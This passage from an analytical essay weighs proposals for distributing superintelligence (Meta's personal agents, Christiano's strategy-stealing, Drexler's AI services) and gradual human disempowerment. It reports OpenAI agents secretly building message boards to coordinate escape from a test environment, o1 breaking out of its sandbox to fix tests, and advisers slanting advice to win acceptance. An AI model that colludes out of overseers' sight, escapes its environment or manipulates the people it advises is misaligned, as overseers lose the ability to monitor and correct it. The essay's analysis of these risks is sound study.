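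So it isn't enough for people to direct a majority of compute. Improvements would have to reach people's agents almost as soon as the self-improving system found them, and outsiders would need some way to measure how each developer divides its compute and how efficient its best system has become. Rival companies and governments would have to accept the same limits. People would also need effective control of their own agents, because compute that runs someone's personal agent counts as "directed by people" in Zuckerberg's scheme even if the agent draws up all the plans and its owner only approves them.

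If a billion people were happy with their agents, that would be good evidence that the agents were pleasant and useful, but much weaker evidence that they served their owners' interests in matters the owners couldn't judge. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing them, the industry must have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. But people can only reject an agent for faults they notice, and in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could hardly tell when an AI was misleading them.

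### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this kind of argument more precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI not aligned with people could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Money and compute are examples of flexible influence, because their holder can use them for many different ends.

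The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the strategy herself, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then always win, which is impossible. The proof relies on both players having the same moves available.

If the assumption holds, people who start with 80% of the world's resources can expect to end up with roughly 80% of the influence. An unaligned AI might find a brilliant investment, but the people's own AI would find it too. Nobody would need to ban or even defeat the unaligned AI. But Christiano made the assumption for the sake of argument, and he and his commenters discussed many ways it could be false.

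A secret efficiency gain is one of the simplest advantages an unaligned AI could have. If it gets 100 times as much out of each chip, it is effectively much larger than a group with the same number of chips. People also can't copy some strategies because their bodies are vulnerable. An AI that doesn't eat or breathe could threaten to spoil the harvest or release a pathogen, but its human opponents couldn't make the same threat without endangering themselves.

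The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a subtler problem in the comments. Users make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will lose ground to one that has no user. Say a woman tells her agent to put all her savings into her brother's restaurant. The agent rates this as a terrible investment but does as she asks. A competing AI with no user puts its money into something better. After enough decisions like this, the unaligned AI has a larger share of resources, even though the personal agents were just as capable and did what their owners said.

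Christiano replied that the agent should act on what the user would prefer after thinking it over, which is broader than obeying such instructions. She might prefer to make money and make sure she stays in control of it. Dai suspected him of switching between two meanings, using narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano said he had meant preferences on reflection throughout. Another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that the woman might now be quite unhappy with an agent that obeyed the preferences she would have after reflection.

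Meta's plan has the same problem, because Zuckerberg doesn't say whether his agents would follow what the woman wants now or what she would want on reflection. If her agent follows her current wishes, she keeps effective control of her savings but probably loses some of them. If it overrules those wishes, she may end up richer, but she can no longer change what happens by changing her mind. An agent could warn her and then obey, as a good accountant would. That would prevent many of the worst mistakes, but not those that people insist on making despite the warning.

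Christiano also worried that some people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Balance-of-power arguments tend to overlook this possibility because they count everyone's resources as being on the human side.

### Whether copies of one model can check each other

For quarrels between users, it doesn't matter much that everybody has the same model. A billion copies of Meta's agent could oppose one another wherever their users did, just as two copies of a chess program can play each other because each plays the side it is given. One copy could dispute an invoice that another had sent.

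Whether agents are copies of the same model matters a great deal when the fault is in the model itself. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of missing a particular kind of deception. If ten agents with independent weaknesses all look for it, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten billion. If the ten are copies with the same blind spot, the chance may still be close to 10%. Or suppose training had given Meta's model a slight tendency to steer people towards choices that made them more dependent on it. The superintelligent lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit would share that tendency, so neither would object to it.

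Copies may also cooperate when they should be working separately. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and recreated the boards after OpenAI found and deleted them. The episode doesn't show that personal agents would collude, because OpenAI's agents weren't serving billions of users with opposed interests, but it is a reason not to rule that out.

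Zuckerberg says the balance would be even better with several leading developers whose models had different values. This fits awkwardly with his view of alignment, because if every agent takes its values from its user, the developers' models have no values of their own that could differ. The models would probably still have different faults, which is the more useful kind of variety. But he also wants the law to protect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and distillation could spread faults from one company's models to another's.

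The private mode would make shared faults harder to find, because some might be obvious only across a million conversations, and nobody would be able to read them. Users still have good reasons to want it, since an agent that knows everything about them would be frightening for anyone else to read. The open-weight models would make such faults easier to find, because independent researchers could test the models without asking Meta.

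Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, made a related objection on the day the essay came out. According to Shimabukuro (2026), an account written with the help of an AI, Goertzel thinks that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If all the agents run in Meta's data centres and under Meta's licences, the users balance each other, but Meta keeps power over all of them.

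### What people would do with their agents

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks it hardly matters whether Meta wants superintelligence to replace workers. He was responding to Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, but his objection applies equally to the later essay. Futurism quotes him as saying that if everyone, including business owners, gets a personal superintelligence, they "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". User alignment makes this more likely, because an agent that serves its owner's goals has no reason to protect her employees' jobs.

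Zuckerberg has since given an answer of sorts. He says compute will always be finite, so if people can use AI to invent extremely valuable things, it will make more sense to use compute for that than for automating existing jobs. In an auction, though, an employer who could replace a clerk on $60,000 a year would be willing to bid almost $60,000 for the compute to do it. Some inventors would surely bid more. But Zuckerberg's argument relies on scarce compute to protect jobs, and he also warns that self-improvement could make compute plentiful. If AI did become 100 times more efficient, replacing the clerk would take a hundredth of the computing power, and there would probably be enough for both the employer and the inventors.

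Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, objects to the auction for a different reason. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), he writes that auctions allocate resources according to purchasing power, not human need. Everyone might have a superintelligent lawyer, but a company could buy its lawyer a thousand times more thinking time than a tenant's free version gets. Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has the lawyer with a world where everyone does, but leaves out the more likely one, where everyone has some access and a few people have far more.

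Brandtzaeg agrees with Zuckerberg that a single centralized superintelligence would be dangerous. But he thinks equal access to an agent would not give people equal power, because the owners of the data centres would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Few people could build a rival. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* puts Meta's 2026 capital spending budget at $145 billion, largely for data centres.

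He also argues that some decisions can't be personal. A billion agents could each find their owner the quickest way to work, but a town has to decide together whether to build a tramline. Good agents might make that easier by explaining the plans to residents and helping them negotiate. Zuckerberg isn't proposing to abolish town councils, but his plan offers people far more as customers than as voters.

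### An older objection to giving AI to everyone

The founders of OpenAI made almost the same argument in 2015, when the new organisation planned to share its work with everyone. Sam Altman said that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, as the good majority of humans does now, and Elon Musk agreed that many AIs were better than a few. In his reply on Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that they kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as though it were a microwave. He wrote that he would "cry tears of joy" if an evil person managed to control the first superintelligence, because somebody would have learned to control one.

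Alexander thought the real contest was between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join him and put his team far ahead. But if he then publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world effectively decides how fast everyone moves.

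He didn't think wide distribution was always a mistake. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, there will be many systems of similar ability, and it makes sense to worry about who has them. If AI jumps from animal-level to superhuman intelligence within weeks, giving everyone a copy is useless, because very little time would pass between the first useful AI and when nobody controls the AIs.

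Events since then have looked more like the slow case. Alexander's example of a sudden jump was an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI took about eleven more years to get to the Riemann Hypothesis, and several companies have models of broadly similar ability, which is some support for Zuckerberg. But Alexander's case for distribution also depended on AI being easy to control, and Platformer notes that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI hacked people and organisations this year during routine security tests. A self-improving system that became 100 times more efficient would also be much closer to the fast case, so Zuckerberg's plan works best if his own worry about self-improvement turns out to be wrong.

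Alexander was probably too relaxed about concentrated power. He expected governments to break up any company that got too strong, and he found the idea of Google taking over the world tolerable compared with extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would reasonably weigh these dangers differently.

His objection also applies to only part of Meta's plan. Dr. Amoral can download an open-weight model, remove its safety limits and run it wherever he likes, and nobody can recall it. He can't do that with an agent that runs on Meta's computers, which Meta could correct or shut down. Hosted agents leave a great deal of power with Meta, which is Goertzel's complaint. Open models take that power away from Meta, but then nobody can undo a mistake.

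### A warning from inside Meta

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published his own essay on 22 November 2026. TheWrap quotes him as saying "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or keeping control with a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field. He criticised colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

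Wang connected this with Meta's plan the next day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He said the path was not inevitable and that Zuckerberg had called on all developers, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their compute to serving people and customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

That pledge at least partly answers the first of Wang's worries, because a limit on compute would presumably slow self-improvement if companies kept to it. But the pledge is stated in terms of compute, so it doesn't account for how efficiently a system uses its share. Even if "the vast majority" meant 95% of all compute, a self-improving system that had the other 5% and kept its gains to itself would outweigh everyone else by about 5 to 1 at Zuckerberg's figure of 100.

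The second worry is harder for Meta because it doesn't depend on who gets the compute. If people couldn't keep control of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are, giving each of them one wouldn't help. Meta could keep its personal agents well below that level, but they would then be a poor defence against a stronger system elsewhere. Wang may have another arrangement in mind. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta's own approach is part of the default path.

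In the same follow-up post, Wang said he was proud that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months to put safety first. Zuckerberg had warned in August that any policy that slowed American releases, even by a month, could add significant risk to American leadership. A company's own decision to wait isn't a government policy, and Zuckerberg allowed for taking more time when American developers were well ahead. But during those months, Meta had a powerful model that the public didn't, a small version of the situation Zuckerberg considers most dangerous.

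## Drexler's proposal for superintelligent services without a ruling agent

Alexandr Wang doubts that people could keep control of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks nobody needs to build one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get superhuman ability in every field from a large collection of separate services, each of which does a limited job and then stops. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The collection as a whole would be superintelligent, but no single system in it would have a plan for the world.

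Knowing how the world works doesn't by itself give a system any aims in it. Drexler's model case is translation. An excellent translation service might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge to translate the text it was given, and its job would end when the translation was finished.

Nobody can list every service that people will ever want, so the collection is comprehensive only if it includes the service of developing new ones. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler described the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It is both a forecast and a recommendation, and the recommendation could still be good even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

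### How the services fit together

Every service has a defined task, a limit on time and computing power, and an end point. Developers can enforce these limits even if they don't understand how the system works inside. They can choose what information it receives, keep the model small, and restore a saved copy after each job so that nothing carries over to the next. Drexler also expects training to help. A system trained to do one task well and efficiently scores lower for any effort it spends on something else, so it will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

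Some services propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry them out. Engineers already ask outsiders to attack their designs, and Drexler thinks this would still work if both sides were superintelligent. The client can always take a plan to a competing service. A critic can also be a fixed program that reads a plan, lists its faults and keeps no record of it. Such a program can't bargain with the planner or adapt its behaviour to suit anyone. People then choose among the plans that survive this criticism.

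Drexler also treats AI research as a set of services. He points out that it consists of many different jobs, such as inventing training methods and designing chips. AI can take over these jobs one at a time, and each improvement speeds up the next. I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, but in Drexler's proposal no single system has to rewrite itself. People would set the goals and watch for trouble without taking part in each step, so they wouldn't slow the research down.

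Drexler thinks developing better training methods is safe because a method has no effect on the world until somebody builds a product with it. But the products could inherit any flaws in the method. The people overseeing the work would also need to keep pace with it, and the software company studied by He and colleagues couldn't find enough reviewers even for its own code.

### A hospital network, from brief to opening day

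Drexler worked through the examples of engineering design and medical research. The same structure would suit a regional health board with £4 billion to spend on new hospitals for two million people.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide | What people must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Ask the board what it wants and suggest things it may have forgotten | Aims, budget and limits | Which trade-offs residents would accept, such as a longer ambulance ride to a better surgical unit |
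| Specification | Turn the brief into measurable requirements | Whether to approve the requirements | Whether the numbers capture what the board meant |
| Design | Draw up competing plans, simulate them and score them | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| Criticism | Look for faults, and for residents who would lose out | Which criticisms the planners must answer | Which faults matter, and whether the critics are independent |
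| Choice | Present the surviving plans with their costs, benefits and risks | Which plan to adopt, if any | Whether the forecasts are believable and whether a better plan is missing |
| Building | Order materials and schedule work within a fixed budget | Safety approvals and changes to the plan | Whether the buildings match the plan |
| Running | Allocate beds and staff minute by minute, and report results | Whether to change course at each yearly review | Whether patients are better off |

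The board could easily lose control at the specification stage without noticing. "Everyone should be able to reach emergency care quickly" might become a requirement that 95% of residents live within 30 minutes of an emergency department. That allows a plan to leave out 100,000 people, and the cheapest plan will leave out those who are most expensive to reach. A board member who knows the region will think of the islands, but one who sees only the percentage may not. Drexler's remedy is another service, trained on news, law, history and fiction to predict what people would object to. It might well catch this problem, but it could miss the islanders' objections because they probably write little of the news.

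Board members don't need to know how to design an operating theatre. Suppose voters replace the board with one that wants 40 village clinics and no large hospitals. If the new board gives a new brief and the services design good village clinics, the board has effective control, even though it does almost none of the thinking. This example answers Mitchell Porter, who expects whoever does the thinking to rule.

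The board's veto is also useful. If it rejects every plan, it loses only the time and computing power needed for another round of design, whereas the minister of transport would have got even more motorway by refusing. The board would lose so little only while the old hospitals remain open.

### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

A service could still slant its description of a plan to get the board to accept it. Drexler proposes changing how developers score the advice. Let *p* be the chance that the board accepts a plan, *V* the value of the result if it does, and *W* the value if it refuses. If developers score the service on what eventually happens, its expected score is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*, which it can raise by raising *p*.

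Suppose the plan would save 1,000 lives a year and refusing it would save 200. If the adviser discloses that two popular local hospitals will close, the board has a 40% chance of accepting the plan, for a score of 520. If the adviser leaves out the closures and the chance rises to 90%, the score rises to 920. Drexler would score the adviser on *V* alone, the result if the board accepts. The score is then 1,000 with or without the closures mentioned, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding them.

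This neat idea is harder to apply than it looks because developers can observe *V* only in places that accepted the advice. An adviser trained on those results could score well by writing advice that only well-run regions accept, since hospitals there would have done well anyway.

A ten-year plan also involves more than one decision. Even if developers score the plan on the assumption that it will be signed, it scores better if no later board cancels it, so the adviser has a reason to favour contracts that are ruinous to break. To remove that incentive, the scoring would also have to treat the later decisions as given, but then a plan would get no credit for being easy to change.

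Drexler himself was more worried about the market. He thought competition would often favour systems that manipulate people unless something counteracted this tendency. If advisers compete for clients, the most popular may be the most flattering, just as false news often attracts more attention than true news.

### Whether agents would outcompete the services

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs confined to giving information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act. Such an AI has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. It also learns less than an agent, which can choose what to try next and see what happens.

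Drexler concedes that a person would be far too slow for missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks strategy is different because quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options just as well. People can also decide in advance how to respond quickly. For example, American nuclear strategy took decades of planning, yet it allows for an immediate counterstrike.

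How well this works depends on how long the rest of the project takes. If the health board spends two weeks choosing a plan, that adds about 0.4% to the length of a ten-year building programme, but it would add 14% if robots could build the whole network in 100 days. For a software system that AI could redesign in a day, the same two weeks would make the project take 15 times as long. So as AI gets better at everything else, people's choices take up a larger share of the total time, and a rival that skipped them would gain more. Drexler suggests that a leader in a hurry could make a quick gut choice from a menu of excellent options, but she would then be relying almost entirely on whoever wrote the menu.

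His answer about learning is stronger. Self-driving cars can pool their experience, and the developer can use it to train the next version centrally, while each car drives where its passenger wants to go. The system learns from acting, but no car needs a goal beyond its current trip. This works best for tasks that people repeat millions of times, which isn't true of building regional hospital networks.

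The short post *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself. The best plan for the hospitals may therefore be to put the planning system in charge of them. The board could rule this out in its brief, but it would then have to accept a plan that is worse on paper.

### Whether many services add up to one agent

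In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) broadly agrees that AI services will surpass people in many areas before any single system surpasses them in general. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge on something like one agent with goals. If he is right, Drexler's model might describe the early years of advanced AI well but the most dangerous years badly.

Drexler argued that a group of rational agents needn't behave like one agent. Two firms bidding for a hospital contract may both be rational, but they have different goals, and the hospital's board can talk to one without the other. He also thought people read too much into the mathematical result that a rational agent acts as if it were maximising something. A program that does nothing meets the result's conditions, and so does one that translates a page and stops.

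The ministry of transport is an awkward example for Drexler, though. Its officials all have limited jobs and some are rivals, yet the department builds roads under ministers who want railways. Something similar could happen to the health board if one service assigned work to the others, kept the records, and replaced any that did badly. If that service had a standing instruction to improve the region's health, it could pursue that aim for decades through services that each did one small task.

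Drexler's design includes services that coordinate other services, and he admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He wanted more research on how linked services might begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it. In the meantime, the board could end the coordinator's job when the hospitals open and start a new job with new instructions, though the coordinator would lose some useful memory each time.

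### Customers who want an agent

Some customers would order a service with no limits. An investor, for example, might want an agent that makes as much money as it can, by any means, for as long as it runs. Drexler argued that self-improving agents offer "no compelling value" because services can supply everything else that people want from them. That could be true for the economy as a whole but false for an investor who wants an agent in order to avoid thinking about investing, since a service that offered excellent plans would still leave the investor to choose among them.

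Drexler recognised that services able to build anything could build a dangerous agent, and he thought somebody probably would use them that way unless others actively prevented it. He singled out agents that maximise money as particularly difficult. He hoped the services would come first, so that people could use them to prepare strong defences before dangerous agents arrived.

Somebody would have to run those defences and decide which orders the services should refuse. Drexler says his model of AI research is compatible with either strong or weak centralization. One company or government could therefore own all the services, and a design meant to keep a machine from ruling would do little to stop that owner from doing so.

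### What developers built instead

Drexler wrote his report between late 2016 and late 2018, before general-purpose language models had shown what they could do. Some of his forecast has held up well. AI became superhuman at particular tasks while general superintelligence remained hypothetical, and companies sell much of today's AI as a service.

But the components turned out much less specialised than he expected. Developers train a few large general models and adapt them to thousands of jobs. The health board's planner and critic could easily be the same model with different instructions, and they might then share blind spots.

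Drexler's claim about agents has held up worst. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. By 2026, OpenAI was reportedly using 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and Mark Zuckerberg was promising everyone an agent that would work day and night.

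Many of these agents would still count as services under Drexler's definition, which allows for stable agents with bounded tasks. An agent told to fix a software bug has a limited job, even if it works for days. Meta's personal agent fits the definition less easily, because looking after someone's health and finances has no set endpoint.

Limited jobs have also proved less safe than Drexler hoped. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement describes how o1, an OpenAI model, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Drexler expected training to discourage anything that distracted a system from its task, but o1 broke out because that helped it finish the task. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a larger scale in 2026. Limiting a system's task therefore doesn't guarantee limits on how the system carries it out, and those limits need their own safeguards.

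Drexler restated his model in 2023, with language models such as GPT-4 in mind. He still treated general intelligence as a property that a flexible system of services could have, and he encouraged people to look at how such systems are structured. He also tried to correct the impression that he wasn't worried about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated". That remark is consistent with the warnings in his report, but it makes the proposal look more like a recommendation and less like a forecast.

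A health board could still follow Drexler's proposal as a recommendation. It could give general models narrow roles, wipe their memory between jobs, get its critic from a different developer, and keep the decisions in the table for itself. This would be slower and less convenient, and the board would have to keep some people who understood hospitals well enough to reject a bad plan. Its choice also wouldn't bind anyone else, so the investor could still order an agent with no limits unless a law or the company selling it prohibited it.

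## How people could lose influence while every AI system obeys its user

Suppose nobody ever orders the investor's agent with no limits, and every AI system does exactly what its user asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control of the world they live in, because their influence over institutions would shrink as AI replaced the people those institutions depend on. It also argues that this loss could become permanent and even end in human extinction.

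In most rich countries, institutions treat ordinary people fairly well. This is partly because people can vote out a government or stop buying from a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think it is also because institutions have needed people. Governments have needed them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, companies have needed staff and customers, and newspapers have needed readers. A ruler who badly mistreated the people he relied on would eventually weaken himself, so even an unkind ruler had a reason to look after them. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

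If AI supplies the work, the revenue and the soldiers, that reason disappears. This can happen even if every system obeys its user. For example, a factory owner asks her AI agent to cut costs, and it replaces her staff, as she wanted.

### Why employers would stop needing workers

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people, who can afford them because they have jobs too. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who have never met her want her money. If AI takes over her job, she has less to spend, and the café's owner has less reason to care what she wants.

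An employer who kept her staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than her rivals. The law widens the gap, because she must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for people but almost nothing comparable for an AI system. People also adjust in advance. A student who expects AI to read X-rays won't spend ten years learning to do it, and a hospital that expects the same won't pay to train her, so it will need the AI sooner.

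Good wages wouldn't prove that the danger had passed. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI begins to take over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

So far, any effect on employment seems to be limited to the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19% is a relative difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean that AI has put a fifth of these young people out of work.

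Economists also dispute the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published their first results in 2025. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply in both countries that year, so the timing doesn't establish the cause. If AI is responsible, the damage could grow even without better AI, since a firm that hires no beginners now will have few experienced staff in twenty years.

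### What citizens could withhold from the state

Even a dictator needs people to staff his police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate this work anyway, often for respectable reasons. AI could answer letters at any hour and catch more criminals, and a government that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals.

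Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If a fifth of the country's workers, earning average wages, went on strike for a year, it would lose 16% of its revenue. Some decades later, the government still raises £100 billion, but only £10 billion comes from wages, and nearly all of the rest comes from companies that run on AI. The same strike would now cost it 2% of its revenue.

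The government would also have less reason to make its citizens productive. Suppose better schools cost £2 billion a year and eventually raise all wages by 5%. In the earlier period, they would bring in £4 billion a year in tax, so even a selfish finance minister would want them. In the later period, they would bring in only £500 million a year.

| Group | What it could withhold when wages supply 80% of revenue | What it could withhold when wages supply 10% |
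|---|---|---|
| Workers | Most of the revenue, and nearly everything the country produces | A little revenue, while AI carries on producing |
| Soldiers and police | The force that keeps the government in power | Little, if drones and surveillance systems do their work |
| Officials and judges | The daily running of the state | Mainly their signatures |
| Shoppers | The spending that most companies live on | Much less, unless they have another income |
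| Voters | Their votes | Their votes |
| Owners of AI companies | A small part of the revenue | Most of the revenue |

Wages can supply a smaller share of revenue and still bring in more tax, however. If AI made the country's revenue ten times larger and wages supplied 10% of that, wage taxes would come to £100 billion, more than at the start. The schools would bring in £5 billion and still pay for themselves, but the strike would still cost only 2% of revenue. So citizens could be well educated and well paid but have very little influence over their government. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is much worse, people can't afford food or energy because AI businesses outbid them for land and electricity.

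As the last row of the table suggests, the owners of AI companies would certainly gain influence at first, since they could threaten to move abroad. But competition between them would leave nobody in effective control, even though every AI system obeyed someone. An owner who insisted on understanding every decision, or who gave up profits to keep a town employed, would lose business to one who left everything to her AI. Replacing an owner with someone who had different wishes might then change very little, because any company that acted on those wishes would lose out to its competitors.

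### When machines pass on the culture

Ideas and customs, from recipes to religions, have also lasted only if people passed them on. Those that helped their followers tended to spread, while an ideology that ruined its followers eventually lost followers. Kulveit and colleagues think this put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read stories, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers.

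A small example is Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. By January 2025, a few lines of prompting could bring out a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, whether or not it was good for anyone.

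People would probably welcome much of this change. An AI companion, for example, can be patient at three in the morning, when few friends are. Human art might even flourish while people lose influence. Similarly, many Indigenous artists in North America now make more elaborate work and reach more people than before, but their cultures still have little influence over the countries they live in.

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for signs that chatbots are already weakening people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers counted conversations that had the potential to disempower the user separately from the rarer ones in which this seemed to happen. About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential for severe reality distortion, roughly a serious risk that the user comes away with a false picture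 of the world. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the researchers found that vulnerability was associated with more disempowerment.

These rates come from one company's users in one week, and they measure something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk by the researchers' measure. But a programmer who is thinking clearly when she hands her work to Claude still helps make programmers unnecessary.

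### How one loss leads to another

If workers lost their wages, voters could have the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably content. The payments would keep people fed, but they would reverse this relationship, because people would depend on the government for their income and have to keep it content. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since the payments relieve the economic problem by making people rely on the state just as the state comes to need them less.

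Using the state to protect culture has a similar drawback, since officials who decide what AI may tell people can decide in their own favour. More direct democracy would give citizens a greater say over the state, but it would also give more power to whoever or whatever shaped their opinions.

AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Looser rules would allow faster automation and larger profits, which would pay for more lobbying. Once AI companies supplied most of his budget, the finance minister in the example would worry about their problems even without a bribe.

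### What happened in countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money from oil rather than from their people's work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare them with a future AI economy in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine would take a rise in that share towards 75% as a sign that governments were losing their reason to invest in people. They expect AI to weaken that reason more than oil does, because oil eventually runs out and still needs some people to manage it.

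Oil money doesn't determine how a government behaves. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each country's autocrat had been in power since the 1970s. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones would remove that threat.

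The link between oil and dictatorship is also harder to establish than it looks. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) rated democracy in 113 countries from 0 to 10 between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted a country's score five years later, controlling for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was a long-standing OECD member. He estimated that being as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by 1.5 points.

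Ross found no such effect for exports of food and other crops, which employ more people and bring governments less money. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and goods were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%. Both findings fit the idea that governments answer to the people who fund them. However, oil's effect was much smaller in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people, the model predicted that new oil exports of $10 billion a year would lower its democracy score by 0.93 points if income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

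Countries with oil may be less democratic for other reasons. A fixed-effects model deals with lasting differences between countries by comparing each country with itself over time, and Ross admitted in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he tried one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo took this approach further in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data reaching back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resources to keep countries undemocratic. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

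Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often, and the post-1980 effect held up in fixed-effects models. They also noted that many oil countries had become a little more democratic only because most of the world had, and that other countries had moved further.

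Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry and came to depend on the income. This seems the better explanation of the past half-century. Private companies now receive most of the income from AI, as they once did from oil. Taxing them heavily to support everyone else may be fair and necessary, but it would also give governments the kind of income that helped oil rulers stay in power.

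This debate is mostly about whether dictatorships become democracies, so it provides less evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. But even Saudi Arabia still needs people in its army, and no government has yet managed without both taxpayers and soldiers at the same time.

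### Votes, property and good advice

Norway's voters kept control of the country's oil money, so voters elsewhere might keep control of the money from AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but they expect politicians to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A government that didn't need its citizens would also lose less by taking away their rights. This reply is strongest where democracy is already weak. In a country like Norway, somebody would still have to decide to ignore an election, and courts and rival politicians would have good reason to object while they still could.

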